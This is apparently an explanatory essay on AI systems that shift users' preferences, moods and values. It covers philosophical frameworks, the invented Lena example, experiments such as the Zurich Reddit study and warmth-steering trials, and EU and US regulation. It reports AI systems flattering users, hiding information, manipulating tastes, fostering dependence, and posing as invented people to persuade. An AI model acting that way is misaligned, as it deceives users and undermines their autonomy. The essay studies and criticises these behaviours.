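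Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. For example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

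The three rules that went wrong for Bob and Derek resemble ways developers already train systems. A recommender system that counts clicks uses the preferences a person has at the time. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished answers, then reward the kind those people preferred. This is closer to using a person's final preferences, and it can reward flattery or hiding information. A developer could also learn someone's values once and train a system to pursue them from then on. If a man called Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learned his values, the chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns and stop him from outgrowing them.

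Developers cannot solve the problem just by making a system plan less far ahead. A system that plans only one step ahead gains nothing from changing someone's tastes slowly, but it may offer clickbait, which wins a click today and loses trust later. YouTube tried longer planning partly to avoid this. But changing the person can become worthwhile when a system plans far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two states of mind, in which the person cannot return from the second to the first. If the system can earn a higher average rating after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough period the rule of current preferences always favours changing the person.

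Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. One uses the preferences the person would have had without the system, and another forbids any departure from those preferences. The most cautious, which they call unambiguous desirability, allows an action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. This rule would stop an assistant from converting Bob to conspiracy theories, but it always allows the system to do nothing, and in some of their examples that is the only option it allows. A tutor or therapist who followed it strictly might never be able to start work, because a person's present self would object to almost any important change.

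The model also gives no way to tell which influences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story about Bob may make the influence look desirable, even if all the numbers stay the same. Knowing how much each pupil approves before and after is not enough to distinguish a teacher from a propagandist.

### How the change came about

Nora Ammann supplies one of the missing pieces in the essay series *The Value Change Problem*. She judges a change of values by how it came about, whatever the new values are, and compares three people who come to love jazz:

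- Daniel went to a jazz concert with a friend who loves the music and fell asleep during parts of it, but he suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and comes to love it.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it.
- Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommendation system starts supplying videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

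Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, largely because he directed it himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Elsa's cult took most of that power away from her. Finley's case falls in between, since nobody forced Finley to watch, but a company that earned money from the viewing chose what to show next.

Ammann argues in her workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, that developers should keep AI systems from causing illegitimate changes in people's values and from preventing legitimate ones. Charlie's chatbot would be preventing a legitimate change, as would an assistant that kept offering Daniel rock music because he had never liked jazz before.

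The power to stop is a good practical test for conversation, where stopping is usually possible, but it is less suitable as a universal rule. A patient who accepts a cingulotomy can't stop halfway and get the tissue back, but she may still have made a good choice. Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out some changes people would be glad of, such as pressing a magic button that made everyone peaceful, but she thinks giving up the standard risks something much worse.

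### Limits on how far a system may move someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and propose limits on that influence. Two of these limits are that a system should not increase factual errors that shape people's preferences, and that people should not end up rejecting what has happened to them. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open. They also distinguish what an AI does from how its designers let it present choices, which helps show when a company's interface is responsible for a change.

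Their limits on influence use a baseline, the path the person's preferences would have followed under some other arrangement. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under the baseline. The system must meet two conditions:

- Δ(t) never exceeds a maximum, δ.
- The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period never exceeds a total budget, B.

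As written, δ limits how far a person can move from the baseline, however slowly she moves, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as limiting the speed of change. To limit speed, a company would have to add a separate limit on weekly change.

They leave δ, B and the baseline open. They acknowledge that "no intervention" is the wrong baseline for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction, because recovery would then count as excessive influence.

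### Four weeks with a chatbot

Suppose Lena, an invented user, begins talking to a companion chatbot. When she begins, and at the end of each week, a researcher offers her the same choice between an evening with friends and an evening with the chatbot. The probability that she chooses her friends is 0.70 at first. Among similar people who don't use the chatbot, this probability stays at 0.70. The gap in the table is the distance between Lena's probability and 0.70. The score is an invented measure of how much she prefers the evening with the chatbot, equal to 100 × (0.50 − the probability that she chooses her friends).

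| Time | Probability of choosing friends | Gap from 0.70 | Score for a chatbot evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0 | −20 |
| Week 1 | 0.66 | 0.04 | −16 |
| Week 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −10 |
| Week 3 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −2 |
| Week 4 | 0.42 | 0.28 | +8 |

The numbers measure Lena's choices, so they don't yet prove that her desires have changed. She may have come to believe, wrongly, that her friends find her dull. The researcher should correct any such mistake and offer the choice again. If the probability returns to 0.70, the chatbot changed her beliefs, and it may have broken Kanwal and Tran's rule against increasing errors. If the probability stays near 0.42 for some weeks after she stops using the chatbot, she has probably undergone motivation change.

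If a new antidepressant reduced patients' interest in their friends this much within a month, doctors would want to warn patients. On Levy's principle, a chatbot company should take the same effect just as seriously. Bublitz and Merkel would classify the influence as indirect, because Lena read every message, and they would want to know how much control she had over it.

Under Douglas's test, the change looks significant if friendship is central to Lena's life and the effect lasts. Whether the process was sensitive to reasons depends on what the chatbot did. If it helped her notice that evenings with her friends usually ended in drinking she regretted, and she would have gone back to them if they had stopped drinking, she was responding to a reason. If instead it sent affectionate messages at unpredictable moments and she found herself waiting for the next one, the process resembles a loot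 box, and the company would need her consent. Agreeing to try a friendly chatbot would not be enough unless she knew that it might weaken her wish to see her friends.

Zohny and colleagues would ask whether the chatbot had bypassed Lena's reasoning and left her feeling that the new wish was not her own. If she is perfectly happy to stay in, her mental integrity is intact on their view. Ammann would ask whether she had chosen to change in this way and could stop. If the chatbot pleaded with her whenever she tried to log off, her change would be closer to Elsa's than to Daniel's.

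The scores show why it matters which of Lena's preferences count. Suppose she spends one evening with the chatbot at the end of each of the four weeks, when she would otherwise have seen her friends:

- By her initial preferences, the four evenings score 4 × (−20) = −80.
- By her preferences at each moment, they score −16 − 10 − 2 + 8 = −20.
- By her final preferences, they score 4 × 8 = +32.

A developer who judged the chatbot by Lena's final preferences would conclude that it had done well. One who used her current preferences and stopped counting at week 4 would conclude that it had done slightly badly. But if her preference stayed at 0.42 and she spent one evening a week with the chatbot, each further week would add 8 points, bringing the total to +4 by week 7, even if the chatbot got no better at keeping her company. Under the most cautious rule the chatbot fails, because on the first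 evening Lena would have preferred her friends.

Lena's approval at week 4 would probably satisfy Kanwal and Tran's condition that she not reject what has happened. But her approval has the same weakness as Ruth's later endorsement, since the chatbot helped form the preferences behind it. Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence depend on the baseline, not on her approval.

### How the baseline changes the result

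Suppose a regulator sets δ at 0.20 and B at 0.50. Both figures are arbitrary. The table compares Lena's four weeks with four possible baselines. Its numbers are made up, except those for the no-chatbot case and Lena's own record.

| Baseline | Probability of choosing friends, weeks 1 to 4 | Largest gap | Total gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.60 | Fails both limits |
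| A competitor's chatbot | 0.68, 0.64, 0.58, 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.20 | Passes both limits |
| Lena one week earlier | 0.70, 0.66, 0.60, 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.28 | Passes both limits |
| A volunteer who helps lonely people meet friends | 0.74, 0.78, 0.82, 0.86 | 0.44 | 1.00 | Fails both limits |

Lena behaved the same way in every row. If a company is compared with its competitors, as it would naturally like, an entire industry could draw people away from their friends without any one product appearing to do much. Comparing Lena with herself a week earlier detects sudden changes but not gradual ones. If she drifted away by no more than 0.10 a week, the total would not pass 0.50 until her probability of choosing friends had fallen below 0.20.

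The no-chatbot baseline is best for finding out what the product did. It requires a comparison group, because Lena might have been withdrawing from her friends anyway. If similar people without the chatbot had also fallen to 0.42 by the same steps, the gap would be zero and the chatbot would not be to blame. The volunteer is a better comparison if the company advertises its chatbot as a treatment for loneliness, much as Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. The chatbot could leave Lena no worse off than she would be without help and still be much worse than the help she was looking for.

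Even with a suitable baseline, the limits measure only the size of a change, not its direction. If a chatbot had helped Lena overcome her shyness, so that her probability of choosing friends rose to 0.74, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.98, the gaps would be identical and the chatbot would fail in the same way. A breach is therefore a good reason to examine how the change happened and whether she wanted it before deciding whether to condemn the product.

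Averages can hide a change completely. Suppose half of a chatbot's users become more sociable and rise to 0.98, while the other half withdraw and fall to 0.42. The average is still 0.70, so a company that applied the formula only to its average user would report no influence. It would have to follow users individually to find those who had withdrawn.

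## What experiments show about AI changing moods, attachments and values, 2012 to 2026

Lena's figures were invented, but researchers have tried to measure similar changes in real people. Most of their results concern beliefs, moods or attachment to a system, and any of these can change while a person's motivation stays the same. For example, a user may be upset when a favourite chatbot disappears but forget it within a week.

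### Two experiments on people who had not agreed

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread between friends online. Its software already chose which posts appeared in each feed. For some users, it also left out a share of the posts containing a positive word, and for others, a share of those containing a negative word. The share ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

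In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported that Facebook users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves and slightly more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The effects were tiny, at most about one word in every thousand a user wrote. Counting words is also a crude way to measure mood. The software would have scored "not happy" as positive, and someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact.

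The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Forbes reported that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided its ethics board did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had used only the results. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of any way to opt out, but did not retract the paper. Facebook announced a stricter internal review process in October 2014.

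Kramer defended the experiment by pointing out how small the effect was. But Facebook did not know the effect would be small when it began the experiment, and a small average does not rule out larger effects on a few people. The 689,003 users must have included thousands with depression, and nobody checked how they were.

From late 2024 to early 2025, University of Zurich researchers tried to change people's beliefs by running AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second AI model first guessed the reader's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from old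 posts. The researchers falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the AI comments earned deltas, which users award to comments that change their view, three to six times as often as human ones. The comparison was uneven because human commenters chose which posts to answer, and most presumably did not invent a life story to suit each one. A delta also records what someone thought that day, and nobody asked again later.

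A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024 and called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

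People argue differently with an account they know to be AI, but the researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed to debate partners who might be human or AI. The false biographies were much of what was wrong with the study, because a reader who trusts an invented trauma counsellor's experience is relying on evidence that does not exist.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much more careful experiment, with participants' consent. They recruited 3,534 British adults for two trials. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

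The researchers wanted to vary the chatbot's warmth in measured doses. A language model turns the text it is processing into long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained another list, the steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold. Adding this vector to the activations made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. To set the dose, the researchers multiplied the vector by a number, λ, before adding it, using values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

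At positive doses the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, confided in the user and showed an interest in the relationship, while at negative doses it was formal and impersonal. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with λ and the replies stayed coherent. The method also stops participants from changing their own dose. A user can talk a chatbot out of a written instruction to be cold by asking it to act like a close friend, but such requests barely affected a strongly steered model.

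The researchers randomly assigned each person to one dose. They also randomized whether the person discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold, on average | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
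| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| The chatbot was more a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Settled after the first week |
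| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked at the start and the end |

Over time, people liked the warm versions less and the cold ones more, though the warm ones were still slightly more appealing at the end. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5, and full strength put people off. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was about as warm as a dose of 0.28, already fairly close to the dose with the strongest effect.

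Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as showing that people came to like the chatbot less but want it more. The evidence that liking fell is good, since people rated the chatbot after every conversation. The evidence that wanting rose is weaker. It relies largely on sadness at the end of each week, which rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. That sadness may not reflect wanting, since people often feel sad on the last day of a course they don't want to repeat.

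The question about future companionship comes closer to measuring what people want. Among people who had only one session, the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to their answers about a month later, so repeated use may matter. But people in the main trial answered on the last day, before they had tried living without the chatbot, and some may never have acted on the intention they reported. To test behaviour, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. In the main trial, 44% did so, but overall the warm versions received no more goodbyes than the cold ones.

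The researchers also followed each person's answers:

- 45% came to like the chatbot more and to feel sadder when the conversations ended.
- 18% declined on both measures.
- 14% liked it more without becoming sadder.
- 23% liked it less but became sadder, which the researchers consider a sign of dependence.

Some people would land in the last group by chance, because four weekly answers show a trend only roughly. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the worrying pattern. When warmth was combined with emotional conversation, it was about one more for every 11.

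Warm versions of the AI lifted people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, warmth had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness or social connection, although the trial was large enough to detect a modest benefit. People assigned to emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than those assigned to politics. They were no worse off than people in a separate trial who had only one session, so the political conversations may have helped, rather than the emotional ones doing harm. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

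The experiment could not isolate warmth completely. Warmer models agreed with users more on a standard test of flattery, so some of the attachment may have come from users being told they were right. The main trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows what difference warmth makes among people who use one, but not whether they would have been better off spending those ten minutes on something else.

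Participants could press a button to end a conversation and report harm, and at the end the researchers explained their aims and gave advice on relationships with AI, none of which Facebook's users received. Still, some participants left more interested in AI companionship, and some of them might have refused that change if asked beforehand.

### Moral judgements after two weeks

In April 2026, researchers at the University of Hong Kong reported that five-minute conversations with a chatbot could shift moral judgements for at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults rated eight events, such as a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They talked to the chatbot for five minutes after rating each event, then rated it again. For four of the events, the chatbot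 discussed the event and tried to change the rating, and for the other four it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. The participants signed consent forms but did not know that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Forty-seven of them rated the events once more 14 to 16 days later.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with 26 of the people who completed the study, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after neutral chats. The paper reports these shifts as Cohen's d, which measures a change relative to how much scores normally vary. A d of 0.8 is usually considered large. For leniency, d was 0.83 immediately and 1.05 at follow-up. For strictness, it was 1.58 immediately and either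 2.07 or 2.27 at follow-up (the abstract and results section give different figures).

These numbers are hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. It argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Simply thinking about the event for five minutes might have moved ratings the same way. The control chats cannot rule this out, because they were about cats and dogs. A better control would have been a chatbot that discussed the event without taking a side.

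Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, an effect called regression to the mean. The researchers checked for this by separating the control events that people had first rated above 5 from those rated below 5. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, which supports an immediate effect of the moral conversations. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that persuasion lasted. But the fall in the control ratings also narrowed the gap between the two groups, so part of the apparent two-week effect would probably have happened without any persuasion.

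The paper's claim that people were unaware of the influence is weak too. Its evidence is that they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but someone can notice an attempt at persuasion without disliking it. Their views on punishment also did not change consistently, although one might expect them to if their values had shifted. A chatbot can probably move moral judgements, at least briefly, but the study did not test whether anyone came to want or do anything different.

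### Replika compared with word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano did check what people went on to do. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing the New York Times' word games, and 155 finished.

The Replika users and the players did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. After one week and after two, the Replika users had a stronger desire for company, scoring about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.5 for the players. The difference had disappeared by day 21. The researchers interpret this as a desire for human contact, but the questions were only about wanting someone to talk to, support or company, and a chatbot might have satisfied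 some of those wants.

Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who replied had kept using it, while 62% of the players had kept playing the word games. These people reported what they had done, whereas Kirk's participants predicted what they would do. If the chatbot had created a lasting desire in most people, more of them should have returned to it. Still, six of the 65 who replied were using Replika regularly, and the trial was too small for us to learn much about them.

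Some people may also be more susceptible than others. Those who most wanted company at the start tended to see more human qualities in Replika, and those who saw more of these qualities reported greater effects on their social lives, mostly good ones. But their scores on a separate scale of social health did not change correspondingly. Perhaps people who enjoy a chatbot tend to credit it with improvements that others cannot see. The researchers found no greater effect on people with poor mental health or low self-esteem, though only 31 of the Replika users were in that group.

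A researcher paid these people to talk to Replika, whereas someone who downloads it after a divorce may use it for hours a day and have fewer alternatives. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had AI companions talked to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their impressions of it had begun to resemble their impressions of their own companions. People used to AI companions may bring the same habits to any chatbot, and a trial of newcomers would miss this.

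Other trials have found mixed effects. Guingrich and Graziano describe a three-week study in which 118 people grew to like a chatbot called Mitsuku less and confided in it less. In a five-week study of 149 people, those who talked to a chatbot about their feelings became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. In the 28-day trial of 981 people using ChatGPT, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people, but they all used the chatbot, so both changes might have happened without it.

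### A chatbot designed as treatment

Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built, had much better results. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. On a 27-point depression scale, people with depression improved by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Four weeks later, the improvements had grown to 7.9 and 4.2. Anxiety and concerns about weight also eased more with Therabot.

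The contrast with Kirk's result is smaller than it looks. Therabot's users were ill and had more room to improve, and their program was built around established methods of therapy. They also knew they were getting treatment while others waited, which can itself make people feel better. The trial had no group that talked to an ordinary friendly chatbot, so it cannot show how much the therapeutic design contributed. It also tested a supervised chatbot, since staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct unsuitable replies.

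Recovery from depression can bring back lost desires, but only one of the nine questions on the depression scale is about lack of interest or pleasure in doing things. Ruth could have counted as a success if she was sleeping well and no longer dreading the morning, even though her tools were up for sale. Merner's team asked brain-stimulation patients beforehand which traits they feared losing, and a trial of a therapy chatbot could easily include the same question.

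### How often it happens in ordinary conversations

Trials show how a chatbot can affect volunteers, but not how often people encounter such influence in daily life. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, published an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). To protect privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations, and researchers saw only summaries. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

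The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They counted a value judgement as distorted if it departed from the values the person really holds. They found a severe risk of distorted value judgements in about one conversation in 2,100, and of distorted beliefs in one in 1,300. Severe emotional attachment appeared in about one in 1,200. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind of distortion. Even the lowest of these rates matters for a service with millions of conversations a day.

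People often change their moral views by talking things over, so the researchers had to separate distortion from ordinary moral learning. They did this mainly by instructing the classifying model to check whether the user or Claude was making the moral judgment. Suppose a user asks what a good person would do for a friend in an abusive relationship. If Claude asks what worries her and she works out her own answer over ten messages, the model should record no distortion, even if she ends up with a new view. If she repeatedly asks whether she was wrong and accepts each verdict, it should record a risk. Offering several perspectives, helping someone learn and reassuring a person in crisis are all acceptable.

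This is close to Ammann's standard, under which a change is legitimate if the person directs it. It is sensible for moral advice but less suited to changes in motivation. A user who loses interest in her friends over months of pleasant chat may never ask for a moral verdict, so the model would not flag distorted values, though it might flag her attachment. The instructions also exclude cases where Claude only agrees with values the user has already expressed. Yet constant agreement could keep someone from outgrowing a value, as happened to Charlie with his therapy chatbot.

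Sharma's team measured risk because a single conversation seldom reveals what someone valued before or did afterwards. In the main sample they found signs that people had acted on distorted beliefs, or had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it ("it wasn't me"). They found no confirmed case of distorted values, but this is weak reassurance because confirmation required the user to recognise the problem and mention it in the same conversation.

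Users' ratings point to the same difficulty. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with at least a moderate risk got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when people seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. Risky conversations became more common in this rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

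### Which results concern lasting motivation

Few of these studies looked at people after the influence had stopped:

| Study | Kind of change measured | Final measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Mood, judged from words | During the experiment |
| Zurich | Belief | When the reader awarded a delta |
| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | Attachment, mood and intention | Last day of use |
| Hong Kong | Moral judgement | Two weeks after one session |
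| Guingrich and Graziano | Social health and continued use | Four weeks after the trial |
| Therabot | Mood and other symptoms | Four weeks after the main treatment period |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of risk to beliefs, values and actions | Within the same conversation |

Only the Replika trial checked afterwards whether people still sought out the chatbot, and most did not. There is therefore little evidence of lasting changes in motivation among typical users. The trials don't show that such changes are unlikely in heavy users, because none followed them for long. A convincing trial would give people a real choice like Lena's before they began using the chatbot, when they stopped and some months later. It would also need enough participants to study the minority who became strongly attached.

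### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice removed GPT-4o, a model that many people were attached to, from ChatGPT. The first time was on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and withdrew the older, noticeably warmer model without warning. Users protested at once. Some said they had lost a friend or partner, and one wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others missed a tool that suited their writing or work. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was probably several hundred thousand people, and many of them protested again.

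The protests are good evidence that some users were deeply attached to GPT-4o, since many had kept choosing it for months after a newer model arrived. They can't show how common this was, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post. They also don't show that GPT-4o created the need for company, since a lonely person may have wanted it all along and found it there.

Grief is also not a sign that the attachment was bad for users, since people grieve for good friends too. OpenAI could have learned more by asking volunteers how they were doing a week, a month and six months after the model disappeared. If most had stopped missing it within two weeks, their distress would look like the end of a habit, but if they still wanted it after six months and had not gone back to other people, that would be much better evidence that their motivations had changed.

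OpenAI knew by August 2025 that removing the model would hurt some people. When it removed the model again, it gave users about two weeks' notice. That was long enough to save old conversations, but doctors who switch off a brain stimulator also watch the patient for a relapse. OpenAI could at least have let the most attached users cut down gradually and told them where to find help.

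## Rules for AI that shapes mood and motivation, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI decided for itself how much notice to give GPT-4o's users. Since 2024, though, legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to limit how companies may design such systems. Most of their rules aim to prevent serious harm, stop deception or protect children, and few depend on whether an adult agreed to a change in what she wants.

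### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) banned eight AI practices, two of which concern influence on behaviour. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception, and 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerable people. Both bans have applied since February 2025. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

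The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how officials should read the two bans, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning. A company breaks the ban on manipulation if four conditions all hold:

1. It sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
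3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission reads the condition about techniques broadly, counting influence that people notice but cannot control or resist, so an AI-driven version of Douglas's loot box might qualify even with published odds. The company does not have to intend the manipulation. A chatbot may learn manipulative habits from its training data or from people who rewarded them when rating its answers during training. The Commission would not treat the manipulation as purposeful if it is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions.

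The condition about distorted behaviour also does not require intent, because an effect is enough. The effect need not have happened yet if there is good evidence that it is likely. Officials normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, but they may look at particular individuals instead when a system tailors its influence to each person. This suits companion chatbots, whose average effect can be misleading.

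The Commission sets a demanding standard for an informed decision, which requires a person to understand her options, their risks and the AI system's possible effects on her own behaviour. Lena, the invented user who came to prefer evenings with her chatbot, knew that she was talking to software and what it cost. If nobody told her that the chatbot might weaken her wish to see her friends, she lacked information the Commission thinks she needed.

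### How much harm is enough

Lena would still have to show significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. The Commission counts psychological and financial harm as well as physical injury. Officials should consider how severe the harm is, whether it lasts or can be reversed, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are.

Two of the Commission's examples concern companion chatbots. The first is an app that could fall under the ban because it uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicide. The second is a human-like companion that reads users' emotions. This makes users more engaged but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, so the companion is lawful. Lena's case falls between the two. She sees less of her friends and is content, so an official would have to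 decide whether a lasting loss of interest in friendship is itself a psychological harm. Ruth's loss of interest in violins would raise the same question.

The harm condition can leave out consent, as in the Commission's example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers this outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and the benefit to health outweighs it. It does not require the smokers' consent. On Douglas's account, influencing them in this way without consent would probably infringe their rights, however good the result. Other European laws, such as those on personal data, might still prohibit such a chatbot.

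Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Officials must also show distorted behaviour and significant harm here, but not that the system impaired an informed decision, because the law treats these people as less able to protect themselves. One of the Commission's examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to keep the child playing.

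Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this article, because anyone can be lonely. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count. Companion apps may attract lonely people in particular, but a company that exploited a lonely widower could break the law only under the stricter conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

### Consent and medical treatment

Consent can make an otherwise forbidden technique permissible. The Commission gives the example of a language course that uses subliminal cues to help people learn faster. The course is not manipulative if the company is open about the method and users freely agree to it. Users must consent to the technique itself, which is much more specific than agreeing to use the product.

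Under recital 29, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, the two bans do not affect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment for a mental illness or physical rehabilitation, if doctors follow the applicable law and medical standards. The Commission gives the example of subliminal treatment by AI with the explicit consent of the patient or the patient's legal representative.

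The recital lets a representative consent, so it is more permissive than California's law on psychosurgery, which accepts consent only from the patient. This difference is reasonable for a treatment that the patient can stop, but a person with dementia may be unable to notice a subliminal technique, let alone object to it. The recital does not require independent review of such cases, though national medical law may.

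### Two further European proposals

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would regulate companion chatbots more directly. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, reports that companies would have to avoid simulating personal relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would also cover general-purpose chatbots. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

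Roeingh asks how a company could test for a dependency that emerges only over time. Kirk's comparison of warm and cold chatbots partly answers this, but all the participants were adults, and few parents would want a company to test which version their child becomes most attached to. A company might do better to make its chatbot less warm and study how children who already use it respond.

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act in November. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban any online trader from designing an interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Unlike the AI Act, it would not require officials to prove significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in the largest cases.

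The proposal would also let people turn off addictive features that encourage compulsive spending, such as persistent prompts, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). This would give adults a choice about one kind of influence on what they want, but a person who already wants the prompts is unlikely to look for the setting. Leaving such features off until she asks for them would be better, because she would choose before they had affected her. Because the rule concerns spending, it might not cover a free chatbot that draws people away from their friends.

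Both proposals still need the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

### Companion chatbot laws in twelve American states

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027.

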